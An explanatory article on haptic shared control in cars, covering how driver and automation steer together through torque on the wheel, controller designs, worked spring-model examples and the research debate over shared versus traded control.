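# Haptic shared control: driver and automation steering together

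## What shared steering is and how it differs from supervising

In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation steer a car together. A motor and the driver's hands both apply torque to the steering wheel all the time, and their combined torque turns the car. "Haptic" refers to the sense of touch and limb movement. The main alternative is traded control, in which either the driver or the automation steers while the other waits or watches. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) wrote up a debate about the two approaches that they had staged for students over ten years. One of them argues that haptic shared control may remedy known problems with automation, such as drivers losing track of what is happening around them. Another argues that traded control will do more for road safety.

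A driver in the left lane of a highway is about to pass a truck that is driving right along the line between the lanes. She wants to move a little to the left within her lane in case the truck swerves.

Under haptic shared control, her hands are already on the wheel and steering, with help from the motor. The motor applies a guidance torque toward the path the automation is following, here the middle of the lane. When she turns the wheel to the left, she feels the torque build up against her hands. She pushes slightly harder, and the car moves over and stays there for as long as she holds the wheel against the torque. Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015), in *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*, call this a "driver-led uncooperative" state, in which the car goes where the driver steers it while the motor pushes the other way. Once past the truck, she relaxes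 her arms, and the same torque brings the car back to the middle without her having switched anything on or off.

Under traded control, the automation steers alone. If the driver does nothing, the car passes a truck in the middle of the lane. If she wants more room, she has to take over by turning the wheel hard enough to exceed an override threshold. The resistance then disappears and she steers by herself. Afterwards she brings the car back to the middle of the lane and either re-engages the system or waits for it to resume.

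### Sharing and trading

The terms "sharing" and "trading" come from work on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) used "sharing" when a human and a computer work on the same task at the same time, and "trading" when they work on the same task at different times. A driver who steers by hand while adaptive cruise control keeps the distance to the car ahead is working at the same time as a computer, but on a different task. De Winter and colleagues therefore classify steering and speed separately. With a haptic steering wheel and adaptive cruise control, the driver shares the steering and trades the speed. If a gas pedal that pushes back against the foot replaces the cruise control, the driver shares both.

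*A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles Theory and Applications* notes that the field never standardized the 1978 definition, and Sheridan later described shared control as supervising some variables while directly controlling others. By that description, ordinary cruise control with hand steering would seem to count as shared control.

Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A topology of shared control systems*, proposed something narrower. In their definition, human and robot interact "congruently in a perception-action cycle" on a changing task "that either the human or the robot could execute individually under ideal circumstances". Each part of this rules something out:

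- "Congruently" means at the same time, which excludes traded control.
- The perception-action cycle runs from sensing to acting. A lane-departure warning helps the driver notice something and then leaves the acting to her, so warnings and decision aids fall outside.
- The requirement that either party could do the job alone excludes stability control, where it makes corrections too fast for any human. Some military aircraft are the extreme case, since they cannot fly at all if the computer fails.

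Automatic emergency braking is not shared control either. De Winter and colleagues class it as traded control, because the system overrides the driver and brakes by itself when time is short.

Shared steering includes two quite different methods. In input-mixing, a computer blends the driver's steering command with its own and sends the result to the road wheels. The driver may not feel this blending, and the computer ultimately determines the angle of the road wheels. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply torque to the steering wheel, and its position still determines the angle of the road wheels. Abbink and colleagues prefer haptic shared control for cars because each side can immediately sense what the other is doing and the driver can overrule the automation. They think input-mixing may work well where the automation is always reliable.

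### Partial automation and the driver's job

In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan, who studied the control of distant robots, described a human supervisor who sets intermediate goals and lets the machine reach them. Drivers supervise in much the same way when they set a speed and a following distance and then watch the car keep them.

SAE International, the engineering society whose automation scale the industry uses, classes lane centering combined with speed and distance keeping as Level 2, or partial automation. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), a survey of car owners led by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes Level 2 as the highest level that most systems on sale reach. The car steers continuously to stay near the middle of the lane, but the driver is just as responsible for safe driving as she would be without the system.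 She must watch both the road and the system, because the car can behave unexpectedly, for example by drifting abruptly out of its lane.

Supervising partial automation is difficult to do well. Mueller and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that drivers' attention tends to fade as they use these systems over time, and that texting and other distractions increase. Carmakers can respond with reminders that escalate when the driver seems inattentive. They can also borrow from shared control by designing the steering so that the driver has a reason to keep taking part in it.

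### Three designs that people confuse

Engineers and journalists may use "shared steering" for systems that require the driver to do very different things. It helps to sort these systems by whose job it is to steer during uneventful driving and by what the automation does when the driver turns the wheel.

In continuous sharing, the driver steers the whole time and the motor helps. Griffiths and Gillespie, in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, built an example in a driving simulator. Their controller could follow the road but had no information about obstacles in it, so participants had to steer around every one. The designers also capped the motor's torque far below what an arm can overcome. Lane-keeping assistance that adds torque while the driver steers is a similar but basic commercial system.

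Cooperative lane centering is a form of partial automation. The car can steer by itself while the driver supervises, in some versions with her hands off the wheel. If she steers within the lane, the system stays on and she feels its torque, much as in the truck example under shared control. She and the system share the steering for those few seconds, and then she goes back to supervising.

Noncooperative lane centering is traded control in the strict sense, because it switches off or suspends itself as soon as the driver steers. Some systems resume on their own once the car is back in the middle of the lane, and others need the driver to reactivate them. In their 2023–2024 survey, Mueller and colleagues classed the Ford and Nissan systems as cooperative and the Tesla and General Motors systems as noncooperative. Defenders of the noncooperative design say it prevents mode confusion, in which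 a driver believes the steering support is off when it is on, or the reverse. Mueller and colleagues say it is unclear whether drivers understand these systems any better.

The boundary between continuous sharing and cooperative lane centering is blurry. Abbink and colleagues' definition of shared control requires automation that can steer alone under ideal circumstances, so on an easy road a strong enough guidance torque could keep the car in its lane without the driver's help. The two systems differ in the job that designers give the driver, which is to steer with help in continuous sharing and to watch and step in when necessary in cooperative lane centering. An experiment in which people had to steer throughout is therefore fairly weak evidence of how they would behave in a car that lets them stop steering.

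### Where the idea came from

Steering wheels that push back are older than most of these terms. In 1992 Schumann and Naab tested a BMW with a camera-based heading controller on a proving ground and found that torque cues in curves made no significant difference to how well people drove. When they warned drivers against unsafe overtaking, drivers were more likely to react to a vibration in the wheel than to a sound, but more than half reacted to neither. Steele and Gillespie described these modest results in *Shared Control Between Human and Machine* and found them encouraging. In 2001, at the University of Michigan, they fitted a motorized wheel to a parked John Deere tractor with a screen in front of it. The motor pulled the wheel toward the angle that would return the simulated vehicle to its path. They compared this to a teacher and student steering with their hands on the same wheel.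 Griffiths and Gillespie developed the approach in their 2005 experiments and described the automation as a co-pilot with a hand on the wheel.

A second line of research started in aviation. Airliners had become so automated that pilots mostly supervised them through displays and buttons, and pilots asked, "What is it doing now?" In a NASA report, *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003) proposed the horse as a better model. A rider can read a map while crossing a crowded park because the horse avoids trees and people by itself, whereas a cyclist would have to keep stopping. The rider also feels what the horse is doing through the saddle and reins. She can control it closely on a tight rein or give it more freedom on a loose one, while staying physically in the loop and able to tighten the rein again at any moment. They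 treat the tight and loose rein as possible ends of a continuum and suggest starting with a control stick that pushes back against the hand. They also acknowledge that the comparison has limits, since horses make mistakes and riding takes a lot of training.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology, including Mulder and Abbink, applied a similar idea to the gas pedal. Their haptic pedal can use the same sensors as adaptive cruise control, but it turns the gap to the car ahead into a force on the pedal and leaves the accelerating to the driver. Abbink and colleagues describe a comparison of a haptic pedal with adaptive cruise control in dense traffic on the expressways around Minneapolis and Saint Paul. Drivers preferred the pedal, mainly because they were tired of disengaging and re-engaging the cruise control each time traffic slowed below 40 miles per hour. Their reason reflects a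 limitation of that generation of cruise control as much as an advantage of shared control, and it concerns comfort more than safety. Abbink and Mulder also proposed adjusting the stiffness of the steering wheel around the desired angle to set how firmly the automation holds to its path. This firmness is now called haptic authority.

### What driver engagement means

Some of this early work aimed to free operators to do other things. Flemisch and colleagues wanted the operator to be able to navigate, talk or enjoy the scenery, and Steele and Gillespie had in mind farmers who must run several machines at once. Today's advocates mostly argue instead that sharing keeps drivers engaged, so that they catch the automation's errors. These goals are compatible only if "engaged" means something more specific than paying attention to everything.

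Driver engagement can be split into hands, eyes and thoughts. The hands can be off the wheel, resting on it, or steering, and Mueller and colleagues asked owners separately about having their hands on the wheel and about steering. To study the eyes, researchers use eye trackers, or they black out the road and count how often people ask to see it. Thoughts are the hardest to measure. Researchers usually use the concept of situation awareness, which means noticing what matters on the road, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. One way to test it is to freeze a simulation and question the driver about the scene.

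In Steele and Gillespie's first experiments, a motor that helped with steering greatly reduced drivers' need to look at the road but had no clear effect on their capacity to think. Their hands stayed on the wheel throughout. The 22 participants drove with a blank screen and pressed a button for each half-second glimpse of the road. With the motor helping, they pressed 116 times on average instead of 199, and followed the path about twice as closely. In a second test, the same people drove while counting backwards from 1,000 in threes, to measure spare mental capacity. They managed 123 subtractions with help and 118 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The driving may have been too easy to require much thought, as Steele and Gillespie point out, or counting may draw on different mental resources from steering.

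Griffiths and Gillespie later measured a 29 percent fall in visual demand and, in a separate test, slightly faster reactions to a secondary task, by 18 milliseconds on average. Both teams counted the reduced need to look as a benefit. It is one for a driver who has another machine to watch, but it could be a problem if a driver who is supposed to spot what the automation misses uses the freedom to look at her phone. The tractor study is somewhat reassuring, because people with the haptic wheel still asked for more glimpses near obstacles than away from them. But they knew there would be obstacles and had been told to avoid them at all costs.

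Drivers can also keep their attention on the road when their hands have nothing to do. de Winter and colleagues cite studies in which automated driving improved situation awareness. This can happen when drivers have a reason to stay attentive, probably because the automation frees visual and mental capacity. Experiments reviewed by Mueller and colleagues show that drivers tend to respond sooner and with smaller corrections when their hands are already on the wheel. Having their hands there is of little use, though, if they have not noticed a hazard such as a swerving truck.

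## How a shared steering controller works

A shared steering controller runs in a loop. It estimates where the car is in the lane, chooses a path, predicts how far the car will stray from that path, and converts the predicted error into torque at the steering wheel. The driver adds her own torque, the wheel turns, the car moves, and the loop starts again. The design decisions that matter most to the driver are which path the automation follows and how firmly it holds to it.

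### From the lane to the driver's hands

The controller needs the car's sideways position in the lane and its heading relative to the road. A real car typically gets both from a camera that tracks the lane markings. Researchers often skip this step because a driving simulator already has this information, so simulator results tend to describe controllers with perfect information about the lane. Nishimura and colleagues, for instance, acknowledge that they left out sensor noise, which could make their controller wrongly identify what the driver is doing.

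The simplest reference trajectory is the middle of the lane, stored in advance. A more elaborate controller plans the path as it goes. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Racing Coach*, built one to teach people to drive a simulated race car. Ten times a second, it plans the next four seconds of driving from the car's current position. Shen and colleagues started from a planner designed to drive alone, which treated the edges of the track as hard limits. With a person also steering, the car could end up outside those limits, leaving the planner with no valid solution. They replaced the limits with a penalty that grows as the car strays further, so that the planner can always find a way back to the track.

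The controller then compares the reference trajectory with where the car is heading. Turning the wheel takes time to move a car sideways, so a controller that responded only to the current position would always be late. Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018), in *A New Haptic Shared Controller Reducing Steering Conflicts*, describe an older controller that predicts where the car will be in 0.7 seconds if the steering wheel stays where it is. At their test speed of 24 meters per second, that is about 17 meters down the road. The controller compares this prediction with the middle of the lane at that point and calculates the guidance torque:

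T = Kf (D Δy + P Δψ)

- T is the guidance torque in newton-meters (Nm). One newton-meter is roughly the effect of a half-kilogram weight hanging from the side of a steering wheel.
- Δy is the predicted sideways distance between the car and the reference trajectory, in meters.
- Δψ (delta psi) is the predicted difference between the car's heading and the direction of the road, in degrees.
- D and P set how much each error counts. Scholtens and colleagues list D as 0.08 Nm per meter and P as 0.9 Nm per degree.
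- Kf scales the whole torque up or down. Its value here is 2.

The torque acts in the direction that reduces the error. For a car that will be half a meter left of the middle and pointing 1° too far left, the formula gives 2 × (0.08 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1), or 1.88 Nm to the right. Nearly all of that comes from the heading, since the torque would be only 0.08 Nm if the car were half a meter off but parallel to the road. This controller mostly keeps the car pointing along the road and only weakly corrects its position in the lane.

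Other controllers steer by two points on the road ahead, as models of human steering do. The controller in *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) uses a near point to keep the car in the middle of the lane and a far point to anticipate curves. It also responds to how quickly the error at each point is changing, since people find this tiring to do.

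At the steering wheel, the guidance torque meets the driver's torque and the forces from the tires. Wang and colleagues describe the wheel's motion with this equation:

J φ″ + B φ′ = Td + Th + Ta

Here φ (phi) is the angle of the steering wheel, φ′ is how fast it is turning, and φ″ is how fast that speed is changing. J is the inertia of the steering system and B is its damping, which resists motion. The right side is the sum of the driver's torque Td, the guidance torque Th, and the aligning torque Ta from the tires, which tends to pull the wheel back toward straight ahead. The driver and the motor share the effort when they push in the same direction, and their torques partly cancel when they push in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues limited the guidance torque to 5 Nm so that the driver could always overpower it.

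Diagrams in the IEEE SMC tutorial *Designing and Evaluating Shared Control Systems* (2015) label visual feedback as slow, at more than 200 milliseconds, and add a direct exchange of forces at the wheel. The driver can feel the motor start to turn the wheel before she can see the car change course. In *Complementing Haptic Shared Control With Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance*, Vreugdenhil and Barendswaard (2019) point out that these forces convey what the automation is doing now but not what it is planning to do in a few seconds. A gentle push to the left might be a small correction or the start of a swerve. They explored adding a visual display to provide the missing information.

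Her response to the push then feeds back into the loop. She can relax and let the motor turn the wheel, or stiffen her arms against it. Wang and colleagues' driver model represents this response as a number from 0, for a driver who relies heavily on the guidance, to 1, for one who counteracts it. They fitted the model to 14 men in a simulator. Its average fit to the men's steering torque was 69 percent with guidance and 76 percent without it, a difference the researchers attribute to the complicated interaction between driver and guidance.

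### Four design choices

In the older controller that Scholtens and colleagues describe, the path and the strength of the push are tangled together, so that a designer cannot change one independently of the other. To separate them, van Paassen, Boink and colleagues (2017), in *Four design choices for haptic shared control*, proposed an architecture with four settings:

- The human-compatible reference is the path the automation follows. Ideally it resembles the path a person would take.
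- The strength of haptic feedback is how hard the motor pushes when the car leaves that path.
- The level of haptic support is how much of the steering for the road ahead the motor supplies, even when the car is exactly on the path.
- The level of haptic authority is how stiffly the wheel resists being turned away from the automation's chosen angle.

Feedback and support feel quite different in a curve. If a driver follows the reference trajectory perfectly, feedback alone produces no guidance torque because there is no error to correct, so she does all the turning herself. If she runs slightly wide, the motor pushes her back. With support, the motor helps turn the wheel from the start of the curve because the controller already has the steering angle the path requires. Scholtens and colleagues compare feedback to a teacher who corrects every small deviation, and support to one who shows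 you the way.

In the version they built, the guidance torque is the sum of the two:

T = Kfb (Ks Δy + Kψ Δψ) + Ksup δR

The first part works like the earlier formula but uses the car's current errors instead of predicted ones. Kfb is the strength of haptic feedback, and Ks and Kψ weight the errors in position and heading. In the second part, δR is the steering angle needed to follow the reference trajectory, and Ksup is the level of haptic support.

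Scholtens and colleagues left authority out of their experiment by keeping the wheel at its normal stiffness, 4.2 Nm per radian or about 0.07 Nm per degree. To raise authority, a designer would program the motor to act like an extra spring around the automation's chosen angle. *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control* (Zwaan, 2018) treats this stiffness as something to tune separately from the guidance torque.

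The automation's authority can range from total to none, so the term "haptic shared control" gives very little indication of who is steering the car. In the racing trainer, Shen and colleagues set this authority with an assistance level from 0 to 100. At 100, the motor also cancels out the driver's own torque, so in principle she has no influence. This cancellation fades out as the level drops to 60. Between 60 and 35 the guidance weakens, although the automation can still get the car around the track alone. Below 35 it struggles to do so, and at 0 the driver feels only the simulated road forces.

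### A worked example with two springs

Treating the driver's arms and the automation as two springs attached to the same steering wheel helps show what authority does. Each spring pulls the wheel toward its own target angle, and pulls harder the further the wheel is from that angle. This example uses illustrative numbers and ignores tire forces.

Let θd (theta d) be the angle the driver wants and θa the angle the automation is set to reach. Kd and Ka are their stiffnesses, in newton-meters per degree. The wheel comes to rest at the angle θ where the two torques cancel out:

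Kd (θd − θ) + Ka (θa − θ) = 0

Rearranging this gives:

θ = (Kd θd + Ka θa) / (Kd + Ka)

The wheel settles at a weighted average of the two angles, and whichever side is stiffer gets more of the weight.

Suppose the driver wants to go straight, at 0°, but the automation has misclassified an exit ramp marking as the lane edge and is steering toward 10°. The driver's arms have a stiffness of 0.3 Nm per degree.

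If the automation's stiffness is 0.1, the wheel settles at 2.5°. That is 2.5° from where the driver wants it, so with her stiffness of 0.3 she exerts 0.3 × 2.5, or 0.75 Nm. If the automation's stiffness is 0.6, the wheel settles at 6.7°, much farther from where she wants it, and she exerts 2 Nm, almost three times as much.

She can hold the wheel straighter by tensing her arms. If she raises her stiffness to 1.2, the weaker automation moves the wheel only 0.8°, and she exerts 0.9 Nm. The stronger automation still moves it 3.3°, and she has to exert 4 Nm. Holding the wheel exactly straight would take 1 Nm against the weaker automation and 6 Nm against the stronger. A limit on guidance torque, such as the 5 Nm in the simulator used by Wang and colleagues, would cap that effort.

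If she relaxes completely, the wheel goes to 10° in both cases. On a real road the tires would resist, and the weaker automation would turn the wheel less than 10°. But low authority protects a driver who is holding the wheel much more than one who has let go.

The same disagreement can also occur under traded control, where the automation disengages once the driver's torque reaches an override threshold, here 0.2 Nm. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) used this threshold in a simulator. The automation starts turning the wheel toward 10°, and the driver's arms resist with a stiffness of 0.3 as before. At about 0.7°, her torque reaches the threshold and the automation disengages. The wheel returns to 0° and her effort drops to zero. She gets exactly the angle she wants with a fraction of the effort, but she no longer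 feels where the automation would have steered.

Whether she has to override the automation again depends on how the system resumes. In the design used by George and colleagues, the automation gradually returns once the driver's torque has been below the threshold for more than a second. Her torque is zero as soon as the wheel is straight, so a second later the automation would start steering toward the exit again, and she would have to override it once more. If the system instead stayed off until she reactivated it, she would override it once and then steer without help.

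A driver with a very light grip may also never reach the threshold. If her arm stiffness were below 0.02 Nm per degree, her torque would stay below 0.2 Nm, and the wheel would turn all the way to 10° with the automation still in control.

### Why the torques conflict

In the spring model, the driver's effort comes out as:

effort = [Kd Ka / (Kd + Ka)] × (θa − θd)

The effort depends on how far apart the driver's and the automation's angles are and on how stiff both sides are. Designers can reduce it by bringing the automation's angle closer to the driver's or by lowering the automation's stiffness when the two disagree.

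The angles often differ because people do not drive down the middle of the lane. *Driver's acceptance of trajectory type in trajectory-driven Haptic Shared Control* (Ghys, 2020) uses an earlier classification that sorts drivers into seven styles of taking a curve, some of which cut the corner. Scholtens and colleagues recorded drivers moving an average of about 10 centimeters toward the outside of the road before a curve. A controller that follows the middle of the lane pushes against these habits even when they are safe.

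Timing also matters, because two drivers can take the same path through a curve but turn the wheel at slightly different moments. If the controller responds to the road 0.7 seconds ahead and the driver prefers to turn later, she feels a push before she is ready. She may resist it, then turn the wheel in the same direction herself a moment later.

Lane changes cause a larger disagreement, because a controller following the middle of one lane will resist the driver's move into the next. The automation can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues give the examples of a controller that incorrectly estimates how sharp a curve is, and one that keeps to the middle of the lane when an obstacle is there.

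Researchers measure conflict in different ways. Scholtens and colleagues calculate the share of time that the two torques point in opposite directions, however small they are. George and colleagues multiply the two torques when they oppose each other and exceed 0.2 Nm, so stronger opposition counts for more. A controller that pushes against the driver rarely but forcefully could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

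Eliminating conflict altogether would also be a mistake, because a tired driver who is drifting onto the shoulder ought to feel the wheel push back. But when the controller has only the torques and the car's position, an accidental drift can be hard to distinguish from a deliberate move.

### Moving the reference toward the driver

Scholtens and colleagues tried to reduce conflict between driver and controller by making the controller follow a more human path. They recorded 16 people steering through curves in a simulator and fitted a model to their average path, which became the new controller's reference trajectory. The same people then drove with the new controller, with an older one that follows the middle of the lane, and with no assistance. The driver's and controller's torques opposed each other 2.3 times less often with the new controller than with the older one, and drivers exerted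 3.2 times less torque. But they did not rate the new controller as significantly more useful or satisfying.

It's hard to say how much of this improvement came from the path, because the new controller also provided support torque, which the older one lacked. Scholtens and colleagues think the support mattered a great deal, since the feedback torques were about the same size in both controllers. Some of the fall in driver torque also follows directly from the design. Steering through a curve takes a certain amount of torque, so the driver can supply less if the motor supplies more.

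The model matched people's average path much more closely in right-hand curves (to within about 4 centimeters) than in left-hand ones (17 centimeters), yet there was less conflict in the left-hand curves. Scholtens and colleagues suggest that the less accurate path happened to start toward the inside of the curve, which suited drivers who wanted to cut the corner. But the older controller also produced less conflict in left-hand curves, so the curves themselves may be part of the explanation.

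A path averaged from 16 people may suit none of them exactly. In a master's thesis at Delft, Ghys tested whether a personal path would work better by comparing four reference trajectories: the middle of the lane, the driver's own usual path, the average path of people with the same style, and the average path of people with a different style. The driver's own path consistently led to less conflict, but drivers who were willing to adapt to the guidance also had little conflict with the average path for their style. Some people may therefore not need a personal path, which would help carmakers because a shared path is easier to provide.

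Ghys also found that raising the level of support from 0.5 to 0.92 reduced conflict by up to 87 percent, and that drivers consistently preferred the higher level. These results and those of Scholtens and colleagues suggest that help with turning may matter at least as much as the exact line through the curve.

A path based on past driving doesn't help when a driver needs to do something unusual, such as giving more room to a truck driving on the line. *A New Scheme for Haptic Shared Lateral Control in Highway Driving* proposes a controller that takes account of the driver's torque when it plans the path. If she pushes left, the reference trajectory moves left too, and the motor helps her toward the position she wants. In the spring model, the automation's angle moves toward the driver's, and her effort falls even though the stiffness stays the same. But a controller that follows the driver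 too readily will also follow her when she drifts.

### Inferring intent and varying authority

Nishimura and colleagues use the conflict between driver and motor to detect when the driver is changing lanes. Their controller multiplies the driver's torque and the motor's torque separately by the car's sideways speed, then averages each product over a short period. The average is positive if the torque is in the direction the car is moving sideways and negative if it is in the opposite direction. When the driver's average is positive and the motor's is negative, the two are in the "driver-led uncooperative" state from the truck example.

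In this state, the controller smoothly reduces its guidance according to how much it has been working against her. When the guidance falls to 30 percent of its normal strength, the controller treats her steering as a lane change and moves the reference trajectory to the middle of the next lane. The guidance then builds up again and helps her settle into the new lane.

A simpler rule, tested for comparison, moves the reference trajectory as soon as the car is within 1.5 seconds of crossing the lane marking. This rule made the guidance torque change abruptly. It would also work against a driver who changed her mind halfway, since the motor would already be steering toward the other lane. In a simulator test with five young men in each scenario, neither rule clearly reduced the driver's effort during lane changes compared with driving unassisted.

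When the car is moving the way the motor pushes, this method can't distinguish a driver who is going along with the motor from one who is resisting as hard as she can. The sensor on the steering wheel measures the torque between the driver's hands and the wheel, not the effort of her muscles, and even relaxed arms produce torque because they have weight and resist being moved.

A sensor on the arm avoids this problem. Wang, Suga and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement*, had drivers wear an armband with eight sensors that picked up the electrical activity of the forearm muscles. They used this to measure grip strength as a fraction of the driver's maximum. They then tried two opposite rules, one that reduces guidance from full strength to zero as the grip tightens and one that increases it from zero to full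 strength.

Both rules make some sense, because drivers grip the wheel tightly for different reasons. A driver who wants to take charge would be better off with less guidance, while one struggling with a difficult maneuver might welcome more. In the spring model, gripping harder already shifts the wheel toward the driver's angle, and the decreasing rule shifts it further. Suppose a driver facing the strong automation in the earlier example tenses her arms, raising their stiffness from 0.3 to 1.2 Nm per degree. If the automation's stiffness stays at 0.6, the wheel settles at 3.3° and she exerts 4 Nm. If it drops to 0.3 in response, the wheel settles at 2° and she exerts 2.4 Nm.

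Drivers found the decreasing rule less demanding than either unassisted steering or guidance of fixed strength, but its adaptation to their grip may not have been the reason. Their muscle activity was only about 8 percent of the maximum, so the decreasing rule would have kept the guidance at around 92 percent of full strength for much of the drive, and the increasing rule at around 8 percent. The comparison between the two rules is therefore largely between strong and very weak guidance.

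A sensor that measures how hard drivers squeeze the wheel might be more practical than an armband, which few would wear to drive to work. In *Haptic guidance on demand*, Smisek, Mugge and colleagues had eight people test guidance that depends on grip force. They suggest that grip could work as an intuitive manual override if the guidance malfunctions. It gives the operator direct control over the automation's authority, so the controller doesn't have to infer what she intends.

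### Blended control

Input-mixing, also called blended control, leaves the compromise between driver and automation to a computer. Hu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles*, use this formula:

u = (1 − σ) δd + σ δc

Here u is the steering angle that the computer sends to the road wheels, δd is the angle the driver asks for, and δc is the angle the automation calculates. The automation's share of control is σ (sigma), a number between 0 and 1.

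This is the same weighted average as in the spring model, where the automation's share is Ka / (Kd + Ka). With σ at 0.25, a driver who wants 0° and an automation set to 10° again end up at 2.5°. With the two springs, the driver feels 0.75 Nm pushing against her and can change the outcome by gripping harder. With blending, gripping harder makes no difference because the computer sets the shares. Her steering wheel can stay at 0° while the car turns, and she may feel no torque from the disagreement, so she may first notice it when she sees or feels the car turning. Designers can add a motor that simulates some resistance, but then they decide how much of the disagreement she feels.

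Hu and colleagues let the shares change with how well the two sides cooperate:

σ = 0.5 + κ CI

The computer calculates the cooperation index (CI) by multiplying the driver's steering angle by the automation's and adding up the results over a recent period. If both steer in the same direction, the index is positive and the automation gets a larger share of control, to reduce the driver's workload. If they steer in opposite directions, the index is negative and the driver gets a larger share. The constant κ (kappa) sets how strongly the index affects the shares.

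The formula handles some disagreements badly. If the driver holds the wheel straight while the automation steers toward the exit at 10°, her angle is zero, so the index is zero, the shares stay equal, and the car steers at 5°. She would have to steer away from the exit to get more control. If both steer left, the driver by 2° and the automation by 10°, the index counts this as cooperation and gives the automation more control, even though she wants a much smaller angle. On a shared haptic steering wheel, she would be pushing right while the motor pushed left, and the torques would reveal the disagreement.

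Hu and colleagues tested their controller only in computer simulations, with a mathematical model in place of the driver. The model calculates steering from visual information about the road and doesn't include the driver's hands on the wheel, so the simulations can't show how a person would react if the car turned more than they steered it to.

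## The theoretical case for and against sharing the wheel

The theoretical dispute is mostly about what happens to a driver whose car can nearly drive itself. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. In the debate de Winter and colleagues published in *Ergonomics*, all three debaters accept that drivers face similar problems. Abbink blames traded control for these problems and recommends haptic shared control for as long as drivers are responsible for correcting the automation. De Winter recommends traded control. Petermeijer tries to work out when each is right, and accuses both of cherry-picking. The positions originated in a classroom, which may explain why they are blunter than those in most research papers.

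### Six pitfalls of automation

De Winter opens with six pitfalls, which researchers have mostly studied in people who supervise automation. Abbink expects sharing to help with each of them:

- **Lost situation and mode awareness.** A supervisor stops noticing what is happening around her, or loses track of what the automation is doing. With sharing, she can feel through the wheel where the automation wants to go and when it is reaching its limits.
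- **Deskilling.** People get worse at a task they no longer practice. A driver who shares the steering keeps practicing.
- **Unbalanced workload.** A supervisor has almost nothing to do until the automation fails, and then has too much to do at once. Sharing spreads the work more evenly.
- **Behavioral adaptation.** People use up a safety benefit by taking more risk, as when ships fitted with radar began to sail faster. Abbink concedes that this still happens with sharing. He hopes that drivers who feel the automation's limits will trust it less blindly, and that designers can deal with the rest.
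- **Misuse.** People rely on automation more than they should. Sharing requires the driver to keep steering, and each small error she corrects reminds her that the automation is imperfect.
- **Disuse.** People switch off useful automation because it annoys them. With sharing, a driver can correct the automation without turning it off, and it can learn from her corrections.

Most of these mechanisms depend on the premise that a driver who keeps steering also keeps thinking about the road. Petermeijer finds this plausible but says there was little evidence for it in 2022. He suggests that after long use, a driver might have her hands on the wheel without thinking about the road. In *Haptic shared control* (2011), Abbink, Mulder and Boer had already acknowledged that most of the evidence concerned short-term performance, and called for research on overreliance, dependency and skill retention.

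Abbink also assumes that cars will keep needing human input. Whether they will depends on how good the automation is. He argues that traded control works in aviation because airlines select and train their pilots and put two in the cockpit, and because pilots usually have more time to react than drivers do. De Winter answers that investigators can study automation failures in cars and engineers can remove the causes, as they do in aviation. That would reduce failures, but the driver would still have little time to deal with those that remain.

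Abbink points to almost 400 crashes involving automated driving technologies that US carmakers reported between July 2021 and May 2022. This count shows that failures happen, but without the distance driven, it can't show whether these cars crash more often than others. De Winter argues that the harm from automation should be weighed against the lives it saves.

### Small gains and faint forces

De Winter replies that shared control benefits drivers little. In the lane-keeping and car-following experiments he cites, it was at best modestly better than manual driving, and automation alone can do both tasks more precisely. If precision were the goal, there would be no reason to involve a person. Abbink largely accepts this. He thinks the small gains in safety and comfort give drivers a reason to stay involved, and he expects the main benefit when the automation fails. So the size of the gains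 in ordinary driving can't settle the dispute, although it may affect whether drivers leave the system on.

De Winter also thinks that sharing can cause the mode confusion it is supposed to prevent. A driver who follows the automation's path closely, or holds the wheel lightly, may feel nothing from the motor and so be unable to tell by touch whether the system is on. Support torque would give her something to feel in curves, but not much on a straight road.

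His commercial example is Volvo's Pilot Assist, which needs status lights and hands-on-wheel warnings. He says it increased drivers' workload compared with manual driving. But Pilot Assist also controls speed and following distance, so it is closer to partial automation than to the continuous sharing Abbink recommends.

In *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations* (2011), de Winter and Dodou described a different confusion, about who is in charge. A driver using fully automatic lane keeping knows that her job is to monitor it. With shared control, the guidance can range from barely noticeable to almost fully automatic, and she can't tell from the torque alone whether to follow it or resist. If there is an obstacle in the lane and the automation stays centered, a driver who is used to giving way to the motor suddenly has to push against it. They expected this to increase her workload and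 slow her response.

They also hypothesized that drivers would over-rely on shared control more often than on full automation, because giving way to the motor is comfortable. Abbink's prediction about misuse was nearly the opposite. In support of their hypothesis, they cite research in which intermediate levels of automation did not protect people from complacency, but the people in that research were supervising a process with automated aids, not steering.

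### When driver and automation want different things

Suppose the automation plans to overtake a truck and the driver wants to stay behind it. With shared steering, they push against each other until one gives way. De Winter accepts that software can try to predict what a driver intends, but he considers some conflict inevitable because no prediction is perfect. He also cites research on cars already on sale, in which drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because lane-keeping assistance was uncomfortable. It brings no benefit if drivers switch it off.

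*Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) distinguishes conflicts over which maneuver to make from conflicts over the path to take while making it. A more humanlike reference trajectory can reduce conflicts over the path, but it doesn't help when the driver doesn't want to overtake at all.

Designers have tried to make these larger disagreements easier to resolve. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* (Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller that arbitrates between driver and automation, so that the driver can intervene without deactivating the automation. The controller in *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance* (2022) is partly traded control, because it smoothly deactivates and reactivates the automation according to the situation. It also adds torque to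 prevent a collision with oncoming traffic.

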